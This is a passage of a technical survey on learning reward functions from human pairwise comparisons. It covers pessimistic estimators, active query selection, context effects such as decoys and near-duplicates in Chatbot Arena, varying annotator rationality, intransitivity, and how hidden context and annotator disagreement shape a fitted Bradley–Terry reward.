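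The expected loss is about 0.27. It stays near that level even if the learner collects more comparisons of a₁ with a₂, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1. The average fit still looks excellent, because the error of 2.36 in the first weight affects only one comparison in a thousand and adds just 0.07 to the root-mean-square error. A chatbot developer could face the same problem with thousands of comparisons about politeness and only one about the dose of a medicine.

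### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Zhu and colleagues repair the example with a *pessimistic* estimator, which works as follows.

1. Collect all the weights within some distance f of the estimate. The error bound gives an f for which this set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Score each policy by the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set give it.
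3. Choose the policy with the highest score.

For a single action with features φ, the score is

θ̂·φ − f √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ),

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons. (If Σ has no inverse, λ is added to its diagonal, which isn't needed for the features used here.) The square root is 31.6 for a₁ and a₂, because only one comparison in 1,000 involved a difference in the first feature. For a₄ it is 1.0. The last column of the table uses f = 0.08, which is just enough to include the true weights after the unlucky answer. The agent now picks a₄.

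Pessimism can make the agent choose a worse action. With f = 0.2, the score of a₄ would fall to −0.10 and the agent would pick a₃, losing 0.1 points, which is still much better than losing a full point.

The guarantee has a short proof. If the set contains the true weights, the chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic score. That score is at least as high as the best policy's score, because the agent chose the policy with the highest score. The loss therefore can't exceed the difference between the best policy's true value and its pessimistic score. This difference is small if the comparisons cover the features of the best policy, even if they provide almost no information about bad actions. Li and colleagues relied on the same kind of coverage for recorded demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues show that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the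 √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor.

The method needs one adjustment for the missing state constant. In the earlier example with features (1,1) and (1,0), choices don't determine the first weight, so the penalty on both actions could be arbitrarily large. Subtracting the features of a reference action removes the first feature from both. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

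Nobody can calculate this set exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose, because it keeps the chatbot close to a model whose responses the data cover. It is only a rough substitute, because the KL penalty measures how unusual a response is for the reference model, while the pessimistic penalty measures how uncertain its reward is. A common kind of response can still have an uncertain reward if labellers rarely compared it with anything different.

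### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study how often a fitted reward function orders new pairs correctly. The answer depends on two properties, one of which is the *margin* of a pair, meaning its true reward gap. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the fitted function orders the pair correctly.

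*Connectivity* measures how well the comparisons can distinguish reward functions that disagree on the test responses. It is the lowest value of a ratio over all pairs of reward functions the model could represent. The numerator is the mean squared difference between the reward gaps that the two functions assign to the training pairs. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two functions across test responses to the same prompt. If connectivity is low, two reward functions can fit the data almost equally well but order the test responses differently. In the four-action example, with each action equally common in the test, connectivity is at most 4/1,000.

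For any threshold k, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity/(k² × connectivity).

Here D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the model's flexibility and typically shrinks with more data. Pairs with a margin of at least k can be ranked in the wrong order only if the error exceeds k, and the share of pairs with such large errors is at most the mean squared error divided by k². Unlike Zhu and colleagues' main bound, this one also covers neural networks, but it shrinks more slowly as the amount of data grows.

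One experiment tested the effect of margin, the difference between two items' scores, using a small network and 16 artificial items with known true scores. In one version, the scores were spaced evenly, which kept their order but widened the smallest margins. The network learned the order more accurately when the scores were evenly spaced, especially with few comparisons.

Using only very bad or very good items as the rejected option lowered both connectivity and accuracy. But high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

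They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. All four used fixed features from the same language model. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback and were labeled by another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
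| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The SHP model did better than the two models trained on safety-related data, despite its smaller margins, which suggests that connectivity matters. But four datasets are weak evidence. The PKU-SafeRLHF model was slightly more accurate than the HH-RLHF model, even though its training data has much lower connectivity. The UltraFeedback model had an advantage because it was tested on the kind of data it was trained on. The margins in the table are the models' own estimates, because nobody knows the true ones.

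Margin and Fisher information favour different pairs because of the trade-off described earlier between learning the order of the options and learning the size of the gaps between them.

### Choosing the next question

A learner that can choose its questions can avoid the problem in the four-action example. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference x has the largest √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), again with a small λ if needed. Comparing a₁ with a₂ again would score 1.0, while comparing either of them with a₃ or a₄ would score about 32, so the learner would ask one of those questions next. A hundred comparisons of a₂ with a₃ would estimate their one-point gap with a standard error of about 0.23, which is enough to show that a₃ is better.

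Liu and colleagues describe two broader approaches. *D-optimal design* chooses a batch of questions to maximize the determinant of the total information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region around the weights. Other methods choose the question whose answer is most uncertain or the one expected to be most informative. Many of the design methods approximate the reward model as linear near the current estimate, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks.

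The learner can also choose whom to ask. If labeller j has inverse temperature βⱼ, the information in a nearly even comparison is proportional to βⱼ², so one answer from a labeller with β = 2 gives as much information as four from a labeller with β = 1. This assumes that the learner knows each labeller's β and that β stays the same across topics, although someone may judge code well and medical advice badly.

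Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, used simulations to compare selection rules for school assessment, where teachers compare pieces of student work instead of marking them. At low to moderate noise, a rule based on the uncertainty of each pair's outcome recovered the ranking best. This fits the information formula, because when every item has its own free score, all pairs have equally large feature differences and an even match is the most informative. At the highest noise level, a rule that looked one step ahead gave better rankings. It chose the pair expected to separate the items' scores most clearly relative to the remaining uncertainty.

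Under adaptive selection, each question depends on earlier answers, so the observations are not independent and the usual statistical guarantees may not apply. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that their estimates still converge if the learner sometimes picks a pair at random. They also report earlier warnings that adaptive selection can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Their results concern a fixed list of items, so they do not show which selection rule works best for a reward function that must score responses nobody has compared.

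### Response times and other signs of strength

ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method for using response times, sorts one person's comparisons from fastest to slowest. It treats the sorted list as a Plackett–Luce ranking in which each comparison's score is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected options. An extra item with a score of 0 at the bottom of the list pushes all the gaps to be positive.

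Suppose someone answers one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If the model estimates gaps of 1.7 for the fast answer and 0.5 for the slow one, the ranking has probability

[e^1.7/(e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1)] × [e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1)] = 0.42.

If the gaps were reversed, the probability would be 0.17. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting gives 0.53 in both cases. When the list contains only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry probability, so developers can combine timed and untimed answers.

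The method needed less data than Bradley–Terry in the simulations described earlier, where fast answers indicated strong preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair. They tried three measures of preference strength and repeated each experiment with 30 random splits of the data.

| Measure of strength | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
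| Agreement among the four people | 3.0 points above Bradley–Terry |
| The person's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points above, not statistically significant |
| Response time | performed poorly |

Using agreement also let the method match Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, but measuring agreement requires several people to answer the same question. Response times require no extra annotation, but in MultiPref a long time may not mean a difficult choice, because the annotators also rated several qualities of each response and wrote justifications. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest testing response times on datasets with simpler instructions.

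They also trained agents in four control tasks using simulated preferences, and measured the strength of each preference by the difference in total reward. Policies generally improved, but with only five runs per setting, many differences were within the margin of error.

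## Do people choose as the rule says?

The fitting methods described so far assume that people follow the softmax rule. Under this rule, whether people compare immediate reward or regret, adding an option does not change the odds between the others, and the log odds of choosing A over C equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. The usual fit also assumes that β is the same for every person and every question. Researchers have found violations of all three assumptions, though many are small.

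### Adding a copy of an option

Suppose actions A and B are equally good, and a person picks each half the time. Adding a copy of B gives three options with equal rewards, so the softmax rule assigns each a probability of 1/3. But someone who sees only two real alternatives may still pick A half the time and split the other half evenly between B and its copy. A learner that assumes the rule with β = 1 then infers that A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.5/0.25) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With eight identical versions of B, the false gap would be ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

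The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music as his example. Later authors used a red bus and a blue bus. The Gumbel model fails here because it gives each option an independent error. A person's impressions of B and its copy would rise and fall together, so adding the copy would barely lower the chance that the person chooses A.

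Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a correction for robots that learn from people's movements. Their model, LESS, divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

P(i) is proportional to exp(rᵢ) / (sᵢ₁ + … + sᵢ_K).

After rescaling, the similarity sᵢⱼ is 1 when two options have identical features, and it falls towards 0 as their features move apart. In Debreu's example, the similarities sum to 1 for A and to 2 for each of B and its copy, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the extra option had a similarity of 0.5 to B, A's probability would be 0.43. With two options, the sums are equal and cancel, so LESS becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

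Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on 80 people from Mechanical Turk, three of whom failed an attention check. Each person chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group had two equally short paths, and 47.5% went left. The other group had the same two paths plus two more on the right, and 41% went left. The softmax rule predicts 23% for the second group, and LESS predicts 47.5%.

The result favours LESS, but the evidence is fairly weak. The researchers' test treated the 47.5% as exact, although it came from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the observed choices are about 1.8 standard errors from the softmax prediction, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. People also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

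The choice of model affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. If the demonstrated path resembles many other good paths, the softmax formula divides probability among them all, so the robot learns too little from the demonstration. In simulations, each model recovered rewards better than the other when the demonstrations came from that model.

Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. Neither model could be computed over every possible movement, so both used random samples. When the robot learned from one person at a time to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results across samples of 10 to 100 movements. When it learned from all 12 people together, the softmax was more consistent. Nobody knew the people's true rewards, so Bobu and colleagues could not tell which model was more accurate.

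### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Debreu's objection also applies to choices between two options. Two recordings of the same piece differ in only a few details, so people may reliably choose the better one even if it is only slightly better. Choosing between either recording and a different piece is a matter of taste. The softmax rule can't fit both kinds of choice with one score per option.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this pattern in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. They gave each language model a score and multiplied the score gap by a number k, which they set to 1 for unrelated models:

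log odds of model 1 over model 2 = k(r₁ − r₂).

| Relation between the two models | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that weren't ties, but their results against other models imply only 60.3%. Correlated noise would explain the difference. In Thurstone's model, if the errors of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the errors of versions.

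The pattern held up in checks on prompt topic and model release date. The figure for versions is the least certain, because it is based on 17 pairs and falls to 1.19 if ties count as half a win for each side. A smaller dataset from 2025 gave results in the same direction.

Arena users see only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues ran another test with three. Four language models picked the best answer to each of 200 prompts. The third answer came either from a close relative of one of the other two models or from an unrelated model of similar strength. With the relative present instead of the unrelated model, the log odds of choosing the model it was related to over the other one were lower by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Under Luce's axiom they would not change, while a perfect copy in Debreu's example would lower them by 0.69.

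Even this small shift may arise partly because related models do well on the same prompts. Within single prompts the shift was 0.03, and the interval included zero. In PRISM, where people rated two to four answers on one screen, the shift was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

### Decoys

A third option can also make people more likely to choose the option it resembles. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, in which 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. An organiser then adds a London trip without coffee. If 40% now choose London with coffee, the inferior London trip has acted as a decoy.

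The softmax rule can't produce this result, because an extra option only takes probability from the others. LESS predicts a change in the wrong direction. If the decoy had a similarity of 0.5 to the London trip and almost nobody chose it, LESS predicts that London's share would fall to about 22%.

Psychologists call such results *context effects*. One way to model them is to let each option's score depend on the other options. *DeepHalo* (2026) does this with a neural network. It starts from a fixed score for each option and adds a term for each other option present, then terms for pairs of other options, and so on. If all the added terms are zero, the model reduces to the softmax rule. In the trip example, the decoy must raise London's score relative to that of Paris by at least ln(40/60) − ln(30/70) = 0.44. With nine options, the terms for single other options alone would number 9 × 8 =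 72.

According to De Peuter and colleagues, context effects appear in choices between gambles, choices between products with several attributes, and perceptual judgements. But *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites human studies in which a badly placed decoy had almost no effect or the opposite effect. It also found decoy effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so replacing human labellers with language models may not remove the problem.

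De Peuter and colleagues compared the softmax rule with several alternatives on human choices. In the *linear context logit*, the weight on each feature shifts with the average features of the options on offer. Their own model, CRCS, assumes that people have a noisy impression of each option's value, make noisy comparisons of single attributes, such as which hotel is cheaper, and combine the two sensibly. Under this model, a decoy raises London's estimated value because London clearly beats it on one attribute. A fourth model, LC-CRCS, adds the shifting weights to CRCS. The table gives each model's total loss on held-out choices, where lower is better.

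| Choices | Softmax | Linear context logit | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| The more compact of two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| One of six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Best value of three properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The best alternative reduced the loss by 2% to 6%. These figures may overstate the benefit for ordinary queries, because the choice sets in the hotel and property data were designed to produce context effects.

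The effect on the inferred rewards was larger. Other participants had ranked six sets of voting districts, and De Peuter and colleagues checked whether the rewards fitted to choices between pairs gave the same order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the softmax scored 0.16 and CRCS 0.62. CRCS also benefited from prior assumptions about how people choose, and without them its rewards did not match the rankings well. Still, the comparison suggests that two models with similar predictive accuracy can infer quite different rewards.

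### Does β stay constant?

People differ greatly in how reliably they choose. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap in quality was known. The fitted β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. With a gap of one level, the least reliable person would pick the better bar 61% of the time and the most reliable person 94%.

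Pooled answers from people with different values of β don't follow the softmax rule, even if each person does. Suppose half the answers come from someone with β = 0.45 and half from someone with β = 2.70. At a gap of 1 the pooled log odds are 1.23, so under the rule they would be 3.69 at a gap of 3. They are actually 2.16, because the less reliable person still makes many mistakes at that gap.

Attention also predicted choices in the bar experiment. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, an increase almost as large as that for one more level of quality. People may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it, so this doesn't prove that looking changes the choice.

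There is less evidence on how reliably people judge chatbot answers than on how reliably they judge angles. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. If the two choices were independent and followed the softmax rule, this would correspond to picking the better response about 80% of the time. Agreement was 74% where people had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". The rule predicts more agreement when the preference is stronger, but the sample is too small to establish the difference.

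β may also depend on how similar the options are. Bakshi and colleagues found that in human comparisons of summaries, k was 1.17 for two summaries by the same model, although the effect was not clear in the training part of the data alone. Reward models often learn from such pairs.

The kind of feedback also matters, since comparing two routes is usually easier than steering a robot along one. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied whether a learner should estimate β separately for each kind of feedback instead of fixing it at 1. In their method, people first receive a reward function that the learner also knows, and give feedback as if it were their own. The learner finds the β that makes this feedback most probable, then uses that β to infer unknown rewards.

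A wrong β does little harm if the learner can rescale the reward to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had to choose from 1,000 candidate reward functions, so it couldn't rescale freely. When a learner combines comparisons with demonstrations, each with its own β, rescaling can't correct both values, because one reward function has to explain all the data.

In simulated grid tasks where people followed the softmax rule, estimating β worked almost as well as knowing it. Fixing β at 1 did much worse when people's choices were noisier than that value implies. Setting β too high was more harmful than setting it too low.

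1. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other reward does, whatever β the learner assumes. A low β only makes the learner less certain.
2. If a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. Picking the worse of two options by one point has probability 0.269 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 5 may therefore reject the true reward because of a single slip.

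Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β helped when these people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about chance events. Even for short-sighted people, a learner that knew the exact bias sometimes did better, so estimating β can correct for only part of a systematic error.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a learner should ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that a robot should start with demonstrations and move on to comparisons, but their simulated people made no errors. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people were equally noisy in both, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β. Comparisons are better at low β because they limit the person to two well-chosen options, whereas a careless demonstration could be almost anything.

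Their user study had only seven people, each of whom gave comparisons and demonstrations for five known rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating it helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. This supports estimating β when one kind of feedback is much harder to give, but the method requires people to act on a reward that isn't their own, which a developer can't easily arrange for something like taste in prose.

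### Do preferences go round in circles?

Suppose people choose the pavement over the lane with probability 0.731, and the lane over the lawn with the same probability. The table shows what three conditions then require of the choice between the pavement and the lawn. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines the weakest condition, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives the stronger version.

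| Condition | Probability that the pavement beats the lawn |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.731 |
| Bradley–Terry model, any β | exactly 0.881 |

These conditions concern probabilities, so one set of circular answers does not violate them. As calculated earlier, even a person who follows the rule exactly gives circular answers to these three pair questions 12.7% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found circular judgments at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Rates of this size do not contradict the softmax rule, and they are not direct evidence about people.

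The psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive human choices in 1969. Most later tests assumed transitivity and looked for evidence against it. Toyoda points out that failing to find such evidence doesn't show that people are transitive, and proposes a test that assumes intransitivity and looks for evidence against that instead, which requires a lot of data. If people chose the better option in each pair 60% of the time, confirming weak transitivity at the usual 5% level would take about 106 answers per pair, or about 3,800 answers for the 36 pairs among nine responses to one prompt.

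Chatbot Arena has enough votes to test the Bradley–Terry condition. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* used 15,001 votes on 32 language models and split the log odds into a part that fits some set of scores and a part that circulates around loops. The circulating part made up 4.2% of the total, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). No single loop stood out, and counting ties as half wins weakened the overall result to p = 0.06.

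This is good evidence that no set of scores fits these votes exactly, but it doesn't show that anyone has circular preferences. Log odds can fail to add up even when no majority is circular. The votes also combine many prompts and people, and voters with consistent but different rankings can together produce a circular majority.

*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined triples of chatbots in which most votes favored the first over the second and the second over the third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept this order in 77% of triples in an arena-style evaluation and 57% in a more controlled one. Elo ratings kept it less often in both. Triples whose order was not kept need not be circular, with the third chatbot truly preferred to the first, because a narrow majority in a few votes can easily be wrong.

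Some models can represent circular preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) scores each pair of responses jointly, requiring only that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score. On Arena votes, though, Bakshi and colleagues found that similarly flexible models reduced the loss on new votes by at most 0.02%, and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of chatbots that were not compared in the training data. Any circular preferences in the Arena data are too weak or too hard to estimate to improve predictions much.

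Developers sometimes remove inconsistent choices before fitting. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often intransitive and uses Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation. It kept only comparisons whose labels agreed with both a trusted reward model and a second check by another reward model or by language-model judges. This filtering may remove careless answers, but it also removes genuine preferences that a single score can't represent, so a good fit to the filtered data is not evidence that people follow the rule.

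### The case for keeping the rule

Most reward models are trained on choices between two options, where no third option can change the odds. A developer who never predicts choices from larger sets can ignore decoys and extra copies, although near-copies remain a problem. Pairwise choices also can't be used to estimate how the errors of different options are correlated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves this and shows that the correlations can be recovered from data in which people choose the best of three options. Replacing the softmax with a correlated model would therefore require collecting different data.

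Checking Luce's axiom in general is even harder. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that any test that reliably detects every kind of violation needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of options. Researchers can still test for a particular violation, as Bobu and colleagues did with similar paths.

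The rule is often accurate enough for its purpose. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for near-copies, no two related models changed order, and the largest change in score was 8 Elo points. The uncorrected log odds between related models were about 9% too small. An error of that size matters when estimating how often a new version beats the old one, but much less when deciding which is better.

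People also seem to infer preferences from one another's choices roughly as a softmax model does. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp showed 43 students 47 choices between bags of sweets. The students ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Rankings from a model that assumed the softmax rule differed from the students' average rankings by 2.3 places on average, compared with 7.0 for a model based only on how surprising each choice was. This supports the rule as an account of how people interpret choices, but it is only indirect evidence about how people make them.

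Finally, richer models need more data. De Peuter and colleagues used each model to select 25 questions per person from the property data. The linear context logit had come close to CRCS with the full data, but fell well behind with only 25 answers per person, because it had to learn context effects that CRCS already contained. CRCS needs many example choice sets for its own training, and the researchers suspect that a shortage of these explains its weaker result on cars. It also works only for choice sets of a fixed size.

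Small corrections based on known facts about the options can be more practical. Bakshi and colleagues' correction for related models has six extra parameters, yet it predicted new votes better than models with hundreds. Most of the gain came from predicting ties, though. When they applied the correction to later chatbots without refitting it, the results were too uncertain to show that it improved the head-to-head odds. They recommend that a developer comparing two versions of one model ask people to compare the two directly. In their simulations, about 260 votes were enough to estimate the win rate with a typical error of three percentage points.

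## What does the fitted reward mean when the rule is wrong?

Maximum likelihood returns a reward function whether or not people follow the softmax rule. If they don't, there may be no reward function that reproduces their choices, however much data the developer collects. The estimate still converges to particular values, but their meaning depends on how people choose and which questions the developer asked.

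### The closest Bradley–Terry model

For choices between two options, Pukdee and colleagues proved that the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's true choice probabilities. Take one pair, and let p be the true probability that people choose the first option and q the probability implied by the fitted reward. The average loss on this pair is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] + (a term that depends only on p).

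The bracketed term is the KL divergence between the two probabilities. Training can change only this term, so with unlimited data it minimizes the term's sum over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

If some reward reproduces every p exactly, it makes every bracket zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the weights determine which pairs are fitted more closely. Two developers who ask the same people about the same responses, but in different proportions, can therefore learn different rewards.

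Pukdee and colleagues checked this with two sets of artificial choices. The first set followed the softmax rule and the second broke it, but the same reward came closest to describing both. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were both close to that reward, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second.

An exact fit exists if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for any two responses y and y′ that people compared under the same prompt,

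(how often y beat y′) / (how often y′ beat y) = h(y)/h(y′).

The reward is then ln h. One way to guarantee this is to draw the winner and loser of each comparison independently, given the prompt. For example, a developer might have a strong language model write all the winners and a weak one write all the losers. A response's reward is then the natural log of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. A response that makes up 2% of winners and 0.5% of losers gets a reward of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

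Such data fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but the fitted reward measures what distinguishes the two sources. If the strong model uses more headings, responses with more headings get a higher reward. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit if someone wrote each winner by editing the loser, because the winner and loser are then not independent.

### The reward as a log-probability

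In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) instead interpret the fitted reward as the log of the annotator's implicit probability distribution over responses, plus a constant. They suppose that the annotator has such a distribution and picks between two responses in proportion to their probabilities, which is Luce's ratio rule with probabilities as the scale.

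On this view, a developer who wants a model that matches the annotator could use the distribution itself as the policy. Maximizing the reward would make the robot at the junction always take the pavement. If annotators follow the ratio rule, DPO instead trains a policy proportional to the reference policy times the annotator's distribution raised to the power 1/τ, which mixes what the model already tended to write with what the annotator favours.

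This interpretation is harder to defend when texts differ in length. A text's probability is the product of one factor per token (a word or part of a word), so long texts have tiny probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated annotator. Under the ratio rule, the model preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 about 97% of the time, although it would almost never write such a short sentence itself. Dividing each log-probability by the sentence's length cut this to 5%. The researchers consider the 97% preference for short sentences unrealistic for people. A developer who infers a distribution from the reward therefore has to assume how annotators turn probabilities into choices.

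In their other example of failure, one of two annotators likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. The dataset doesn't record who answered, and a model fitted to the pooled choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee.

Suppose, for example, that the rewards for hot, lukewarm and iced coffee are 0, −1 and −4 for one person and −4, −1 and 0 for another, with β = 1. The first person picks lukewarm over hot with probability 0.269 and the second with probability 0.953, so the pooled probability is 0.611. Lukewarm beats iced with the same pooled probability, and hot beats iced with probability 0.5. A Bradley–Terry model fits these three probabilities exactly and gives lukewarm a reward 0.45 higher than the other two, although neither person likes it best. The check around loops described earlier would not detect the problem.

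In this calculation lukewarm also has the highest average reward, so it would be a sensible choice if everyone had to get the same drink. The mistake is to treat the two people as one person who likes lukewarm coffee.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern in text. A model trained on the pooled choices of two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones, wrote many medium-length sentences. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the trained model wrote both kinds. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had answered, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

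### A majority winner that comes second

Disagreement among annotators can also keep the response that wins all its pairings from getting the highest fitted reward. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone answers according to their ranking. A then beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B always beats C. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

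B comes first because it has the highest average win rate. It wins 40% of the time against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, while A averages 60% and C averages 20%. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fit always orders options by average win rate when people compare all pairs equally often.

1. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This is the gradient condition from maximum likelihood, applied to options that each have their own reward.
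2. If B has a higher reward than A, then B has a better predicted chance than A against every other option, and a better than even chance against A itself. B's predicted total is therefore higher.
3. B's actual total must then be higher too.

Voting theorists call a ranking by average win rate the *Borda count*. The table shows that its result depends on which pairs people compare, even when the annotators are the same.

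| Mix of questions | A | B | C | Fitted probability of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 | 0.424 |
| A–B twice as often as each other pair | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A–B four times as often | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.546 |
| B–C never, the others equally often | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |

The true probability of choosing A over B is 0.6 in every row. The fitted probability matches it only in the last row, because without the B–C question the comparisons form no loop and can be fitted exactly. A learner that favours pairs with nearly even choice probabilities would ask about A and B more often than about B and C, and could rank A first even though nobody's preferences had changed.

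Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If more than a third of those who favour A pretended to rank C above B, B's average would fall below 0.6 and A would come first.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, the day of the week, or random errors of judgment.

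In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. Showing it adds 1.2 points on average, but 80% of users choose the answer without it, so the fitted reward is higher for leaving it out.

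Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward can still rank options by average reward despite hidden context. This holds if the variation the context causes is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, under a mild further condition. Random errors of judgment might meet these conditions. The Pell Grant information does not, because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about most other advice.

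The fit can rank options wrongly even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average reward in every pair. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the larger group's rewards are 10, 1 and 0 and the smaller group's are 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6.0, 1.4 and 0.4, so the majority ranks all three pairs correctly, but the fit still puts B first.

Now suppose the larger group's rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the smaller group's are 0, 10 and 1. The averages become 1.2, 4.6 and 0.4, so B really is best. Since everyone's choices are the same as before, no method that uses only the choices can identify the best option in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for preference learning in general. Whitfill and Slocum's result, described earlier, is the counterpart for a single person.

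### Why pairs cannot always separate annotator types

A developer cannot always discover the groups from anonymous pairwise choices. Suppose half the annotators in one population rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A. In another population, half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the developer cannot tell them apart, however many choices they collect.

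A single question with three options can distinguish the two populations. Nobody in the first population picks B as the best of the three, while half the people in the second do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of methods for training language models on preferences, reports a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues. When there are different types of annotator, pairwise choices do not identify the distribution of preferences, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

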